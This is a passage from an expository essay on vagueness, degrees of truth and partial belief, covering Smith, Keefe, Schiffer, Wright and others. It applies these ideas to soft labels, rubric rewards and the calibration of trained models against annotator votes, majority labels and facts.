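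Changing the rule for "and" does not help. If a man is tall to degree 0.5, critics say that "he is tall and he is tall" should get 0.5, and "he is tall and he is not tall" should get 0. But each part of both sentences has a value of 0.5, so any rule that uses only those values must give both sentences the same result. Łukasiewicz's stricter "and" adds the two values and subtracts 1 (with a floor of 0). It gives the contradiction 0, as the critics want, but it also gives "he is tall and he is tall" 0.

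Degree theorists can keep the minimum rule and cite the experiments, or they can stop calculating a compound's degree of truth from those of its parts. Dorothy Edgington's degrees of truth behave like probabilities, so the contradiction gets 0. Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, another review of Smith's book, finds it implausible that an outright contradiction deserves intermediate confidence and recommends degrees based on sharpenings. Williams also observes that little of Smith's theory depends on the rules for compounds. Most training data doesn't depend on them either, because each label belongs to a simple statement such as "this reply is rude". The objection doesn't undermine reading those labels as degrees of truth, but it matters when a developer calculates the label for a compound from the labels for its parts.

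Someone who accepts degrees of truth can keep classical logic. Smith counts an argument as valid if its conclusion is at least 0.5 true whenever its premises are more than 0.5 true. "Tall or not tall" takes the higher of the values of "tall" and "not tall", which sum to 1, so it is always at least 0.5 true and counts as a logical truth. Williams replies that logic is supposed to guide belief. A classical logician should be certain of "tall or not tall", but Smith ties belief to expected truth value, so he would be only half confident of it for a man who is tall to degree 0.5.

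### What a hearer learns from "true to degree 0.6"

Lawry (2014), in *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, discusses a long-standing complaint by statisticians about fuzzy logic. Suppose a witness to a robbery tells a police officer that "the suspect is short" is true to degree 0.6. It is unclear what the officer can infer from this. If she had instead given a probability of 0.6 that the suspect was left-handed, the standard interpretation would be that she regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if he is. The police could settle that bet by arresting him, but even measuring his height would not settle a bet on "short" if he turned out to be a borderline case.

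Lawry gives the number a meaning with two thresholds. A man at or below the lower threshold is clearly short, a man above the upper one is clearly not short, and anyone in between is borderline. The witness is unsure where the thresholds lie. Suppose she thinks the suspect is clearly short with probability 0.4, borderline with probability 0.4 and clearly not short with probability 0.2. Then "short" is clearly true with probability 0.4 and not clearly false with probability 0.8. Lawry defines the truth degree as the midpoint of these two probabilities, 0.6, which counts a borderline case as half true.

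This definition also explains when the minimum rule is right. In the example, "short and not short" is borderline with probability 0.4 and never clearly true, so its degree is 0.2, whereas the minimum rule would give 0.4. Suppose instead that the witness rules out "clearly not short" and gives 0.2 to "clearly short" and 0.8 to "borderline". The degree for "short" is still 0.6, but the contradiction now gets 0.4, as it would under the minimum rule. Lawry proves that the rule holds in general when the speaker is unsure only about how wide the borderline zone is.

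The officer still needs to know something about the witness's thresholds. If he knew exactly how she assigns degrees to heights, he could work back from 0.6 to a height, but she could have given him the height directly. If he knows nothing about her thresholds, he learns little more than that the suspect is shorter than a man to whom she would give 0.3. A witness who only glimpsed the suspect would also be unsure of his height, so her 0.6 would reflect both that uncertainty and the vagueness of "short". Someone reading a trained model's 0.6 for "short" is in the officer's position, and testing whether the number is calibrated also requires knowing how degrees are assigned to heights.

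### Partly true without being vague

People also call a statement "partly true" when none of its words is vague. Suppose a guidebook says that a bridge opened in 1893 and has four arches. The year is right, but the bridge has three arches. Averaging the two parts gives 0.5, whereas a degree theorist would give the whole statement 0, the minimum of 1 and 0. The average also depends on how the parts are counted. If the guidebook correctly adds that the bridge crosses a river, the average rises to 0.67, although the number of arches is still wrong.

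A statement can also be false but close to the truth, which philosophers call truthlikeness or verisimilitude. If a bridge opened in 1893, then 1894 is a better answer than 1850, but both are wrong. A developer might take off 0.1 for each year of error and give 1894 a score of 0.9. That score depends on the developer's choice of scale and doesn't mean that 1894 has a 90% chance of being right. A historian may even find "1894" more useful than "before 1900", although only the second is true.

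Fact-checkers' ratings combine several of these ideas. The American organisation PolitiFact uses six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. It gives "Half True" to claims that are partially accurate but leave out important details or take things out of context. That covers both a claim with one true part and one false part, and a mayor's claim that crime fell by a fifth, if it did but fell just as much everywhere else. The mayor's claim is entirely true, so its rating measures how misleading it is.

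The ratings are ordered, but the distances between them aren't fixed. A developer who spaces them evenly from 0 to 1 gives Pants on Fire 0, False 0.2 and Half True 0.6. A model trained on those targets with cross-entropy would learn to output 0.2 for claims that the fact-checkers rated False. Someone who read that output as a probability would conclude that each of those claims had a one-in-five chance of being true.

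Rubric scores mostly belong in the same category as soft labels for statements whose parts are each true or false. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, often with points attached. A grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria an answer meets, and developers use the share of points as a reward in reinforcement learning. An answer about a child's fever that meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria gets 0.7. It could lose the other three points for omitting a greeting, a summary and a source, or for giving the wrong dose and the wrong interval and leaving out the warning signs. An average treats the two answers alike. Taking the minimum would give both of them 0, which suits the dangerous answer but is far too low for one that only lacks a greeting, a summary and a source, so a developer has to decide which criteria are essential. Some criteria, such as "explains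 the risks clearly", are vague, and if a grader awards half a point for one of them, the score combines a degree of truth with a count of the criteria met.

A reward of 0.7 also differs from a target of 0.7, because training pushes the model to write answers that score higher, not to output the number 0.7. The model is trained on average reward, so always meeting seven criteria out of ten gets the same average reward as meeting all ten 70% of the time and none otherwise, even though the two are very different for a parent asking about a fever.

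## When a statement is both uncertain and vague

A casting director needs a tall extra, and an agency is sending one of two men, one of 174 cm and one of 183 cm. From what the agency has told her, she gives a probability of 0.8 that it is the shorter man. Suppose that a man of 174 cm is tall to degree 0.5 and a man of 183 cm to degree 0.9. How strongly should she believe that the man being sent is tall? She doesn't know his height, and even if she did, he would still be a borderline case.

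### Expected truth value

Smith, the degree theorist from the previous section, proposed in 2010 that a degree of belief is an expected truth value. This is the average of a statement's degrees of truth over the possible situations, weighted by how probable the person thinks each situation is. For the director, it is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, sets out the general formula before arguing against it. If the possible situations are w₁ to wₙ, P(w) is the probability that the person gives to a situation, and v(w) is the statement's degree of truth in it, then

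degree of belief = P(w₁) × v(w₁) + … + P(wₙ) × v(wₙ).

If the statement isn't vague, v is always 1 or 0, and the sum is the total probability of the situations in which the statement is true. For the bridge, this is the labeller's credence of 0.7. If nothing is uncertain, one situation has probability 1, and the sum is the degree of truth in that situation. Someone who knows that a man is 178 cm therefore believes to degree 0.7 that he is tall. Beliefs about compound statements follow the laws of probability in the bridge example and the minimum rule in the height example.

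When a statement is both uncertain and vague, degrees of belief don't follow all the laws of probability or the rules for degrees of truth. Suppose a man is equally likely to be tall to degree 0.2 or to degree 0.8. The degree of belief is then 0.5 for both "he is tall" and "he is not tall". Under the minimum rule, "he is tall and not tall" is true to degree 0.2 in either case, so the belief in it is 0.2. That belief would be 0 under the laws of probability, and 0.5 if the minimum rule were applied directly to the two beliefs. Williams notes that one law of probability still holds. The beliefs in "A and B" and in "A or B" add up to the same total as the beliefs in A and in B. Here the belief in "he is tall or not tall" is 0.8, and 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.5 + 0.5.

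A model can learn expected truth values without anyone calculating them. Suppose graders know each man's height and label his photograph with a degree of truth, while the model sees only the photograph. If 80% of the men who look a certain way are 174 cm and the rest are 183 cm, cross-entropy is lowest when the model outputs the mean label, 0.58. This doesn't settle whether a person should believe the statement to that degree.

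### Two people who know the height

Keefe's main objection is that the formula leaves too little room for people to differ in how strongly they believe a statement. Suppose Bob and Cam are looking at a man and know that he is 174 cm tall, along with everything else that matters. If forced to draw a line for "tall", Bob would draw it lower than Cam would. It seems natural to say that Bob believes more strongly that the man is tall. But their knowledge leaves only one possible situation, and the statement's degree of truth in that situation doesn't depend on Bob or Cam, so Smith's formula gives both of them a degree of belief of 0.5.

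An anonymous referee replied that this would count equally against the ordinary theory of credence, which also uses objective truth values, 1 and 0. Keefe answers that in the ordinary theory each person supplies the probabilities of the situations, so people can still differ. But once Bob and Cam know the man's height, Smith's formula has no inputs on which they can differ.

That answer is incomplete, because ordinary credences also become identical when people know all the facts. If Bob and Cam have both read the record of the bridge's opening, they should both be certain of the date, and nobody thinks this is a problem for probability theory. In the man's case, however, Bob and Cam can apparently disagree and both be reasonable. No record would show that one of them has the right standard for "tall", and Smith himself accepts that usage allows many assignments of degrees. The referee's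 reply therefore fails for vague words, and the formula does not describe what people actually believe.

It might still describe an ideal. On Smith's view, as Williams puts it, the "Godlike" credence in a statement that is true to degree k is k. Bob and Cam would then be aiming at the same number and missing it by different amounts. But Williams also describes an ideal judge who judges the same statement true a fraction k of the time and false otherwise. Similarly, a language model could write "0.7" every time or answer "tall" in seven runs out of ten. The degrees of truth alone do not determine which attitude is right.

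A simple fix is to replace the objective degree of truth with the degree each person would assign. Keefe says a measure of belief would need something like this. Suppose Cam assigns 0.5 at 174 cm and 0.9 at 183 cm, while Bob assigns 0.6 and 0.95. If both accept the director's probabilities for the man on his way, Cam's degree of belief is 0.58 and Bob's is 0.67. The averaging works as before, but the result no longer measures how true the statement objectively is.

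The repair creates a practical problem for someone collecting labels, because Cam could also reach 0.67 without becoming more generous, by giving the taller man a 42.5% chance of being the one who comes. A call to the agency would then bring Cam's number back into line with everyone else's, but it would not resolve a difference in standards.

### Schiffer's two kinds of partial belief

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer thinks uncertainty and vagueness produce different kinds of partial belief. Standard partial belief is ordinary credence, and it should obey the laws of probability. Vagueness-related partial belief is the attitude of someone who feels pulled both ways about a borderline case without thinking there is a hidden answer. Schiffer holds it should obey Łukasiewicz's rules, which include the minimum rule for "and".

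In *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, MacFarlane explains the contrast with two coins. If both are fair, a person should believe to degree 0.5 that coin A will land heads, to degree 0.5 that coin B will land tails, and to degree 0.25 that both will happen. Suppose instead that coin A is borderline shiny and coin B is borderline old. If someone has inspected them and half believes that A is shiny and half believes that B is old, it doesn't seem irrational for them to also half believe that both are true.

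In *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, the philosopher Wright (2006) compares a vague statement with a precise one about the same man. An observer who has no scales and can't count hairs might be 0.6 confident that he weighs more than 220 pounds and 0.6 confident that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs on his scalp. If the two are independent, the confidence in both should be 0.36, because each guess adds a risk of error. The risks don't seem to add up this way for "He is fat and he is bald", since an observer who hesitantly accepts each half can hesitantly accept the whole.

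The way people ordinarily use "likely" also separates the two attitudes. As shorter and shorter soldiers march past, an observer becomes less confident that the man passing is tall. Wright finds it odd to say that the man is less *likely* to be tall, but it is natural to say that he is less likely to be over 5′10″.

These are intuitions about a few examples, so they give little support for exact values. But Schiffer doesn't need confidence in the compound to stay at exactly 0.5. It's enough if confidence falls by clearly less than multiplication requires, a point Wright credits to Elia Zardini in a later essay, *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases*.

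A person can have both standard and vagueness-related partial belief in one statement. MacFarlane gives the example of John, who doesn't know how much hair Frank has. John gives a 0.2 chance to no hair, which would make Frank clearly bald, and a 0.2 chance to 5,000 hairs, which would make him clearly not bald. He gives a 0.3 chance to 37 hairs, at which he would believe to degree 0.5 that Frank is bald, and a 0.3 chance to 18 hairs, at which he would believe it to degree 0.8. His standard belief is therefore 0.2 that Frank is bald and 0.2 that he isn't. His vagueness-related belief is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.39 that Frank is bald and 0.21 that he isn't. The four numbers sum to 1, as Schiffer requires.

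If John's attitudes at each hair count match the degrees of truth, Smith's formula gives 0.2 + 0.39 = 0.59, combining two amounts that Schiffer keeps separate.

MacFarlane's most damaging criticism concerns compound statements. John is also unsure of Mary's height, and his four numbers for "Mary is tall" are in the table. Schiffer's worked examples suggest multiplying the standard beliefs in two statements to get the standard belief that both are true, and taking the lower of the two vagueness-related beliefs to get the vagueness-related belief that both are true. Similar rules cover the denial that both are true. The four results should again sum to 1, but they sum to 0.97.

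| Statement | Standard belief, true | Vagueness-related belief, true | Vagueness-related belief, false | Standard belief, false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank is bald | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Mary is tall | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Both, by Schiffer's rules | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Both, calculated for each combination | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

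The table's last row shows a way to avoid the error. John has four hair counts and four heights in mind, which makes 16 combinations. If he applies the minimum rule within each combination before averaging, the total is 1. Schiffer's rules go wrong because they take the minimum of numbers that are already averages. Similarly, a developer who has only the averaged soft labels for "rude" and "off-topic" can't recover the right label for both together, even after choosing a rule for "and".

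This doesn't answer MacFarlane's other complaint, that the truth-functionality objection to degrees of truth applies equally to Schiffer's vagueness-related beliefs. Still, he finds the idea of two dimensions of partial belief compelling and hopes someone will work out better rules.

Wright criticizes a more ambitious part of Schiffer's theory, in which Schiffer tries to explain what a borderline case *is* by saying that people in ideal conditions could have vagueness-related beliefs about it. Wright argues that if the meaning of "bald" causes people to have these beliefs, then the meaning is already vague and the beliefs are only an effect of that vagueness. If the meaning doesn't cause them, they could occur with any statement. For example, a neurological disorder might give someone a vagueness-related belief that it will snow tomorrow, but that wouldn't make it vague whether it will snow.

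Such beliefs don't require vagueness either. Wright invents the word "schmall", which applies to anyone under 5′6″ and doesn't apply to anyone over six feet, with no rule for people in between. The word's definition is incomplete, but its limits are sharp. If someone half believes that a man of 5′10″ is schmall, we still can't multiply that degree of belief with others to get their degree of belief in a compound statement.

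In the later essay, Wright adds that people can understand vague words without having vagueness-related beliefs. Two of his imaginary speakers use such words normally but lack these beliefs. One is convinced that "tall" and "bald" have hidden sharp boundaries, so he multiplies his confidence as he would for coin tosses. The other, Hugh, holds every opinion with complete conviction, though he hesitates over borderline cases and sometimes reverses himself.

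These objections count against Schiffer's definition of a borderline case, but not against the distinction between the two attitudes. They also limit what a developer can infer from annotators' numbers. Hugh would label every reply 0 or 1, however borderline, and the believer in hidden boundaries would produce labels that look like credences. Annotators' answers about compound statements can therefore give a clue to what their numbers mean, but those answers also partly reflect their theories of language.

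### Coffee, tea and something in between

Smith rejects the idea that there are two kinds of partial belief, one for uncertainty and one for vagueness. Following a tradition that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, he takes a degree of belief in a statement to be the strength of a person's tendency to act as if it were true. Many factors can affect this tendency, but in given circumstances it has only one strength. In Smith's example, the belief that a dog called Fido is dangerous may be both uncertain and vague, but when Fido barks, a person can't back away slowly and run screaming at the same time.

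Keefe replies that a single action doesn't show that a single strength of belief caused it. Someone who thinks there is a small chance that Fido is vicious may back away, and so may someone who knows that Fido is merely snappish. But the two would respond differently if the owner offered to show them the dog's record.

Strengths of this kind are also hard to measure for borderline cases. A coach who wants a tall player will usually choose the taller of two borderline men. Smith describes such a preference as "the taller the better", but Keefe points out that the coach's belief about who is taller then explains the choice, without any belief that either man is tall to some degree. Comparisons between different words are even harder. Keefe imagines asking someone who wants a red ball and a big rabbit equally to choose between a borderline red ball and a borderline big rabbit, and the choice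 might simply be arbitrary.

Bets don't help much, because nothing would settle an ordinary bet on a borderline case, and Smith agrees that nobody should make one. He defends his formula with bets that pay out in proportion to how true the statement is, and argues that people who follow the formula can't be led into a set of bets that is sure to lose. Keefe considers these bets unworkable because nobody could determine the payout. In training, a grader's label determines it, so a model that outputs 0.6 for a label of 0.5 incurs a definite loss. But the payout then depends on whether the grader is more like Bob or Cam.

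Keefe adapts the clearest case against a single number from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. Someone who wants coffee may have no tendency to reach for a drink on the borderline between coffee and tea, and may not even become keener as the mixture gets closer to coffee.

Compare that drink with a covered cup that is equally likely to hold pure coffee or pure tea. If the mixture is coffee to degree 0.5, the expected truth value of "this is coffee" is 0.5 for both. But a drinker who values coffee at 10, tea at 4 and the mixture at 0, because they find it undrinkable, should take the covered cup, which is worth 7 on average. Another drinker values coffee at 10 and tea at 0, but finds the mixture passable, at 6. This drinker should take the mixture, since the cup is worth only 5 on average. Lifting the lid would also tell either drinker something useful, whereas there is nothing more to find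 out about the mixture.

Smith's number is enough when the value of a drink rises linearly with the degree to which it is coffee. The mixture and the covered cup are then both worth halfway between tea and coffee. One could try to make the number work in other cases by redescribing what the drinker wants. If the drinker wants something that is *definitely* coffee, the cup has a 0.5 chance of satisfying the desire and the mixture has none. Keefe accepts that this may work for the coffee drinker, but not for people who are still fairly satisfied by a drink that is nearly coffee and much less satisfied by one that is slightly further from it.

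*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* makes the same objection to Smith, using a case in which two rational people have identical preferences and the same combined degree of belief but make different decisions. Keefe had already observed that Smith's own advice about betting has this result. Under that advice, a person with a degree of belief of 0.5 should consider a bet if the 0.5 comes from uncertainty but refuse it if it comes from vagueness, so the combined number is of little use without its components.

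Schiffer's distinction separates the two drinks, because the 0.5 is a standard belief for the covered cup and a vagueness-related belief for the mixture, but it doesn't separate every pair of situations that call for different choices. Suppose the casting director also has a man in the studio who measures just under 176 cm and is tall to degree 0.58. The man on his way gets 0.58 too, and since he is a borderline case at either possible height, both numbers are vagueness-related. If the costume fits only men of at least 180 cm, it won't fit the man in the studio, but it has a one-in-five chance of fitting the other man, and she could find out by calling the agency. If a model outputs 0.58 for both men, its output gives her no reason to call.

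## What calibration means under each reading

Calibration is usually defined in terms of "the correct answer", which can be a fact, a vote, or something nobody can look up, depending on how one reads a soft label. A model that outputs 0.7 can pass one calibration test and fail another on the same items because the tests compare the 0.7 with different kinds of answer.

### The definition and its usual measure

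For a yes-or-no question, a model is calibrated if the answer is yes for a fraction p of the inputs to which it gives p. In symbols,

P(Y = yes | output = p) = p, for every p that the model gives,

where Y is the correct answer. With more than two classes, most researchers check only the model's likeliest answer and call its probability the model's confidence. Of all answers with a confidence of 0.9, nine in ten should be correct. A stricter version checks every class. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, give the example of a model that outputs (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) for many inputs. The first class should be correct for 90% of those inputs, the second for 7% and the third for 3%.

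Few inputs get exactly the same output, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.6 to 0.7. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the N answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 80 are correct, and 100 answers at 0.6, of which 70 are correct. Each bin is off by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.10. If a single wide bin held all 200 answers, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.75, and the ECE would be 0.

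Even with sensible bins, a model can have a low ECE without being useful, like the forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) recommend comparing models with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, and using calibration measures only to diagnose faults during development. For the 200 bridges, predictions that use the builder's name get a better Brier score than outputs of 0.7 throughout, though both are equally well calibrated.

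Ferrer and Ramos also stress that nobody has access to the true probabilities outside simulations, so every test relies on a substitute that someone has chosen to trust. In most tests the substitute is a set of labels, and when the labellers disagree, someone has to decide what to record.

### One hundred items at 0.7

Suppose a large panel votes on 100 items, 70% of the votes on each item are yes, and a model outputs 0.7 for "yes" on every item. The table gives the model's calibration error under several reference standards.

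| What "yes" is checked against | Items where "yes" is correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The majority vote | 100 | 0.30 |
| One randomly drawn annotator per item | about 70 | about 0 |
| Settled facts, if the majority is right on 95 items | 95 | 0.25 |
| Settled facts, if the majority is right on 70 items | 70 | 0 |
| Settled facts, if the majority is right on 50 items | 50 | 0.20 |

When scored against the majority vote, the model is always right, but its confidence is always 0.3 too low. It could get an ECE of 0 only by outputting 1.0 for every item, even though some annotators voted no. When scored against a randomly drawn annotator, the model is calibrated, although chance will typically produce a gap of about 0.04 in any one draw of 100 votes.

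People often explain calibration by saying that events given a probability of 70% should happen 70% of the time. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) observe in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that "event" can mean either that the model's answer is correct or that a person chooses a certain label. The explanation fits two rows of the table.

If the items are claims about bridges, the result depends on how often the crowd is right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 39 datasets with both votes and reference answers. Vote shares, treated as probabilities that the answer is correct, were underconfident, with an average ECE of 0.120. Credences from the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each annotator's error rates, were overconfident, with an average ECE of 0.136. On 800 sentence pairs with ten votes each, the calibration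 errors were 0.169 for vote shares and 0.068 for Dawid–Skene.

Singer and colleagues also prove that, as the number of independent annotators grows, vote shares become calibrated against the facts only if nearly all the annotators are right. Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question. With thousands of votes, the majority is almost certain to be right, but its share stays near 0.7. More votes make the share a better estimate of what people say, but it remains about 0.3 too low as a credence in the majority answer. Dawid–Skene avoids this problem, but shared mistakes like those on the deceptive bridges would make it overconfident.

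Temperature scaling, which can make outputs either less or more extreme, reduced the average error from 0.136 to 0.059 for Dawid–Skene, but only from 0.120 to 0.106 for vote shares. One obstacle is that a unanimous vote has a share of exactly 1, which no temperature can change. The 39 datasets also include toxicity ratings, where the reference answer is itself somebody's judgement, so it is hard to say what probability the vote share underestimates.

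Even on factual questions, a language model may spread its probability over several answers for reasons other than doubt. If someone asks for a French city, the model may divide its probability among Paris, Lyon and Marseille, all of which are correct. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that questions with several valid answers raised the usual uncertainty scores for correct answers, which made them overlap more with the scores for incorrect answers. Ambiguous questions had the opposite effect. Models tended to answer one interpretation confidently, with lower uncertainty than for incorrect answers.

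### A predictor that reproduces the votes

Baan and colleagues showed that the majority vote can be a poor standard for measuring calibration. Using the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes per item, they imagined an "oracle" that outputs the exact vote shares for every item. Its top answer is always the majority answer, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only about 75% because people disagree. Its ECE is therefore 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained to classify such sentence pairs, was right 74% of the time and had an ECE of 0.14. By this measure, RoBERTa was better calibrated than the oracle, even though it misrepresented the votes.

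They concluded that researchers should stop measuring calibration against the majority when people inherently disagree. In its place they proposed a condition for each item x and each class c:

P(a person labels x as c) = the model's output for c.

The ordinary definition of calibration pools all the items that get the same output. Under the disagreement reading, the model's outputs have to match the annotators' vote shares on every item separately. The total variation distance measures how far a model is from such a match on an item. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the outputs and the vote shares. If the votes are split (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the model outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the distance is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.2. There are two other measures, one comparing only the entropy of the outputs with that of the votes, and the other comparing only how the two rank the classes.

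Temperature scaling looks much less effective on these measures. When the temperature was chosen on the test data, to give the method its best chance, RoBERTa's ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling made the worst mismatches rarer, but it also reduced the number of items on which the model almost perfectly matched the vote shares. On average, the model's outputs went from more certain than the votes to less certain.

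For comparison, the researchers drew 20 of each item's 100 votes and used their shares as predictions. These were far closer to the full shares than RoBERTa's outputs were, with or without temperature scaling. The 20 votes have a slight advantage because they are among the 100 they are tested against. The oracle's score is perfect for the same reason, since even a model that predicted the population's exact shares would differ from a sample of 100 votes by a few percentage points.

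The oracle's ECE of 0.25 correctly measures how poorly its probabilities forecast the majority verdict. Anyone who has seen a tally of 70 to 30 knows for certain what the majority said, so 0.7 would be a poor forecast of that verdict. A moderator whose rules follow the majority might reasonably want a good one. But the 0.25 does not show that the oracle fails to represent people's views. In their 2024 paper, Baan and colleagues treat both kinds of information as essential. They ask what a user should make of a model that spreads its probability evenly over all the answers, since this could mean either that every answer is plausible or that the model lacks the knowledge to choose among them.

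### Distances when there are few votes

Baan and colleagues also state that their distance is a proper scoring rule, which would make its expected value lowest at the true probabilities. The claim fails in the simplest case, one vote per item. Suppose the true share is 0.7 and the model outputs p for "yes". The distance is 1 − p if the annotator says yes and p if the annotator says no, so the expected distance is

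0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p.

For yes-or-no questions, the distance is the absolute error, which rewards predicting the median, as in training. When the correct prediction is 0.7, the average error is 0.42 at p = 0.7 and keeps falling as p rises, reaching 0.30 at p = 1.

The problem shrinks with more votes. For a true share of 0.7, the best prediction is 0.8 with five votes per item and 0.7 with ten or a hundred, so the problem doesn't affect the results on ChaosNLI. But many datasets have only three votes per item. With three votes, a unanimous yes is more likely than not when the true share is above about 0.79, so predicting 1 gives the lowest expected distance. Models that ignore small minorities then score better than models that represent them accurately.

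Squared error doesn't have this fault, because it rewards predicting the mean, which is the true share however few votes an item has. Recent work often uses squared error summed over the classes, under the name "soft Brier score". Kohli reports it alongside majority-vote measures, and *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports it alongside the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance and so has the same fault.

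A small panel of annotators makes every model look worse than it is, whichever distance a researcher uses. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) measured a total variation distance of 0.57 between GPT-5's labels and people's on the paper's detailed categories. That is closer to the 0.45 between groups of human annotators than to the 0.75 of a randomised baseline. Without the human figure, a reader could not tell how much of the 0.57 was due to the model.

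### Correcting a trained model

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, studied the effect of fitting a calibration correction to majority votes. They built an artificial dataset with three clusters of points, in which annotators agree about the two outer clusters and split 70 to 30 over the middle one. The majority label for the middle cluster is always the same, so temperature scaling can improve the model's fit to those labels by making it more certain. This reduced the ECE against majority labels from 0.033 to 0.011 but raised the ECE against randomly drawn annotators from 0.063 to 0.096. Two other standard corrections had similar effects.

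On real data, the researchers fitted temperatures to majority labels and to vote shares, using the same items for both. For a RoBERTa model on ChaosNLI, the ECE against random annotators was 0.106 when fitted to majority labels and 0.032 when fitted to vote shares. Fitting to a single randomly chosen vote per item worked as well as using all hundred, with an ECE of 0.028. One vote per item was enough because the correction has only one constant to estimate and can average over more than a thousand items. A more flexible correction that gave each item its own temperature didn't help when fitted to majority labels.

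Tao and colleagues check averages, which is a weaker test than the item-by-item condition. If 50 of the hundred items instead had a yes share of 0.9 and the other 50 had a share of 0.5, a model that output 0.7 for all of them would still match a random annotator 70% of the time, so its ECE would be about 0. But its output would be off by 0.2 on every item and wouldn't show a moderator which items are contested.

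In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) found that temperatures fitted to vote shares beat those fitted to majority labels in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The soft Brier score was better by an average of 0.079 for language and 0.003 for photographs. But Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different items. In five of the six language comparisons, the temperature fitted to vote shares also had a lower ECE against *majority* labels (in one case, 0.04 compared with 0.24). If only the type of label had differed, the temperature fitted to vote shares should usually have done worse on that test. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from the choice of items, which makes the experiment by Tao and colleagues better evidence.

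The type of label mattered less in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a paper on rating the severity of cyberbullying. On one measure of distance from the annotators' votes, a model trained on majority labels scored 0.318. Correcting its predictions after training reduced this to 0.237 when the correction was fitted to majority labels, and to 0.233 when it was fitted to the vote distributions. Training the model on the distributions as well reduced it to 0.228. Most of the gain came from making an overconfident model's predictions less extreme, which a correction fitted to either kind of label could do.

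Adjusting a model's temperature can't teach it which items divide people. For a yes-or-no question, it doesn't change how the model ranks items by certainty. If that ranking is poor, the model needs information about the votes during training. Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, found that the uncertainty of models trained on majority labels correlated only weakly with annotators' disagreement. The best method, averaging several separately trained models, reached correlations of about 0.22 on emotions and 0.21 on film reviews. Models trained on vote shares reached between 0.29 and 0.38 across three datasets. Those datasets have only about three to six votes per item, which lowers all the correlations. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, likewise found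 that a RoBERTa model trained on vote shares matched annotators' judgements of moral content better than models trained on majority votes.

*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that a model needs more capacity and more training steps to learn a spread-out distribution than a concentrated one, and that random sampling of the training tokens adds more noise. A model's estimates of vote shares are therefore likely to be worst on the items where people are most divided.

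Such estimates can help decide when a model should decline to answer. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) have a classifier abstain when its output is far from the crowd's view. Nobody has voted on a new input, so a second model has to predict the crowd's view. In daily use, the classifier is therefore compared with another model's predictions, which need to be checked against people's judgments.

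### What could calibrate a degree of truth

Suppose a model outputs 0.7 for "he is tall" on each of 100 photographs, and every man in them is 178 cm. Under the ordinary definition, the model is calibrated on these photographs if about 70 of the men are tall. But the men are all the same height, so by any consistent standard all of them are tall, none are, or all are borderline. If 0.7 is a degree of truth, its calibration has to be measured against something other than the proportion of true statements.

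Height is easy to measure, but turning 178 cm into a number between 0 and 1 requires a curve. *Tolerance and degrees of truth* (2022) cautions that degrees of a property such as youth don't have to be degrees of truth, since one can say that A is younger than B without any extra truth values. If a model outputs 0.7 for a man of 178 cm, it is exactly right by a curve that gives 0.7 at that height but 0.36 too high by Égré's curve, which gives about 0.34. No further measurement would show which curve is better. All reasonable curves preserve the order of heights, so a developer can check that a taller man never gets a lower number, but a model could pass that test while giving 0.2 or 0.9 at 178 cm. On Smith's view, usage allows many acceptable assignments, so a developer could instead check whether the output falls within a range, say 0.66 to 0.74, though someone has to decide where the range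 ends.

Given a list of sharpenings (ways of making "tall" precise), anyone can count the share under which a man of 178 cm is tall and compare the model's soft label with it. The comparison is exact, but it measures the model's agreement with the choices of whoever wrote the list.

For an epistemicist, the 0.7 is a credence about a hidden cutoff. Even if an oracle revealed the cutoff, the 100 photographs would be a poor test of calibration, because the same cutoff decides them all. The model would be off by 0.3 if the men are tall and by 0.7 if they aren't. A proper test would need the cutoffs of many unrelated vague words, and epistemicism holds that those can't be known.

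The remaining option is to ask people. If 70% of speakers call a man of 178 cm tall, a developer can check the model's 0.7 against that figure as easily as for the rude reply. The check is useful, but it tests the model against an annotator share, which can be far from the degree of truth if everyone votes the same way. The share also depends on whether people are asked about "tall" or "not tall", as in Alxatib and Pelletier's line-up experiment. A theorist who defines truth by usage can accept the share as the degree of truth, but then has to say which question defines it.

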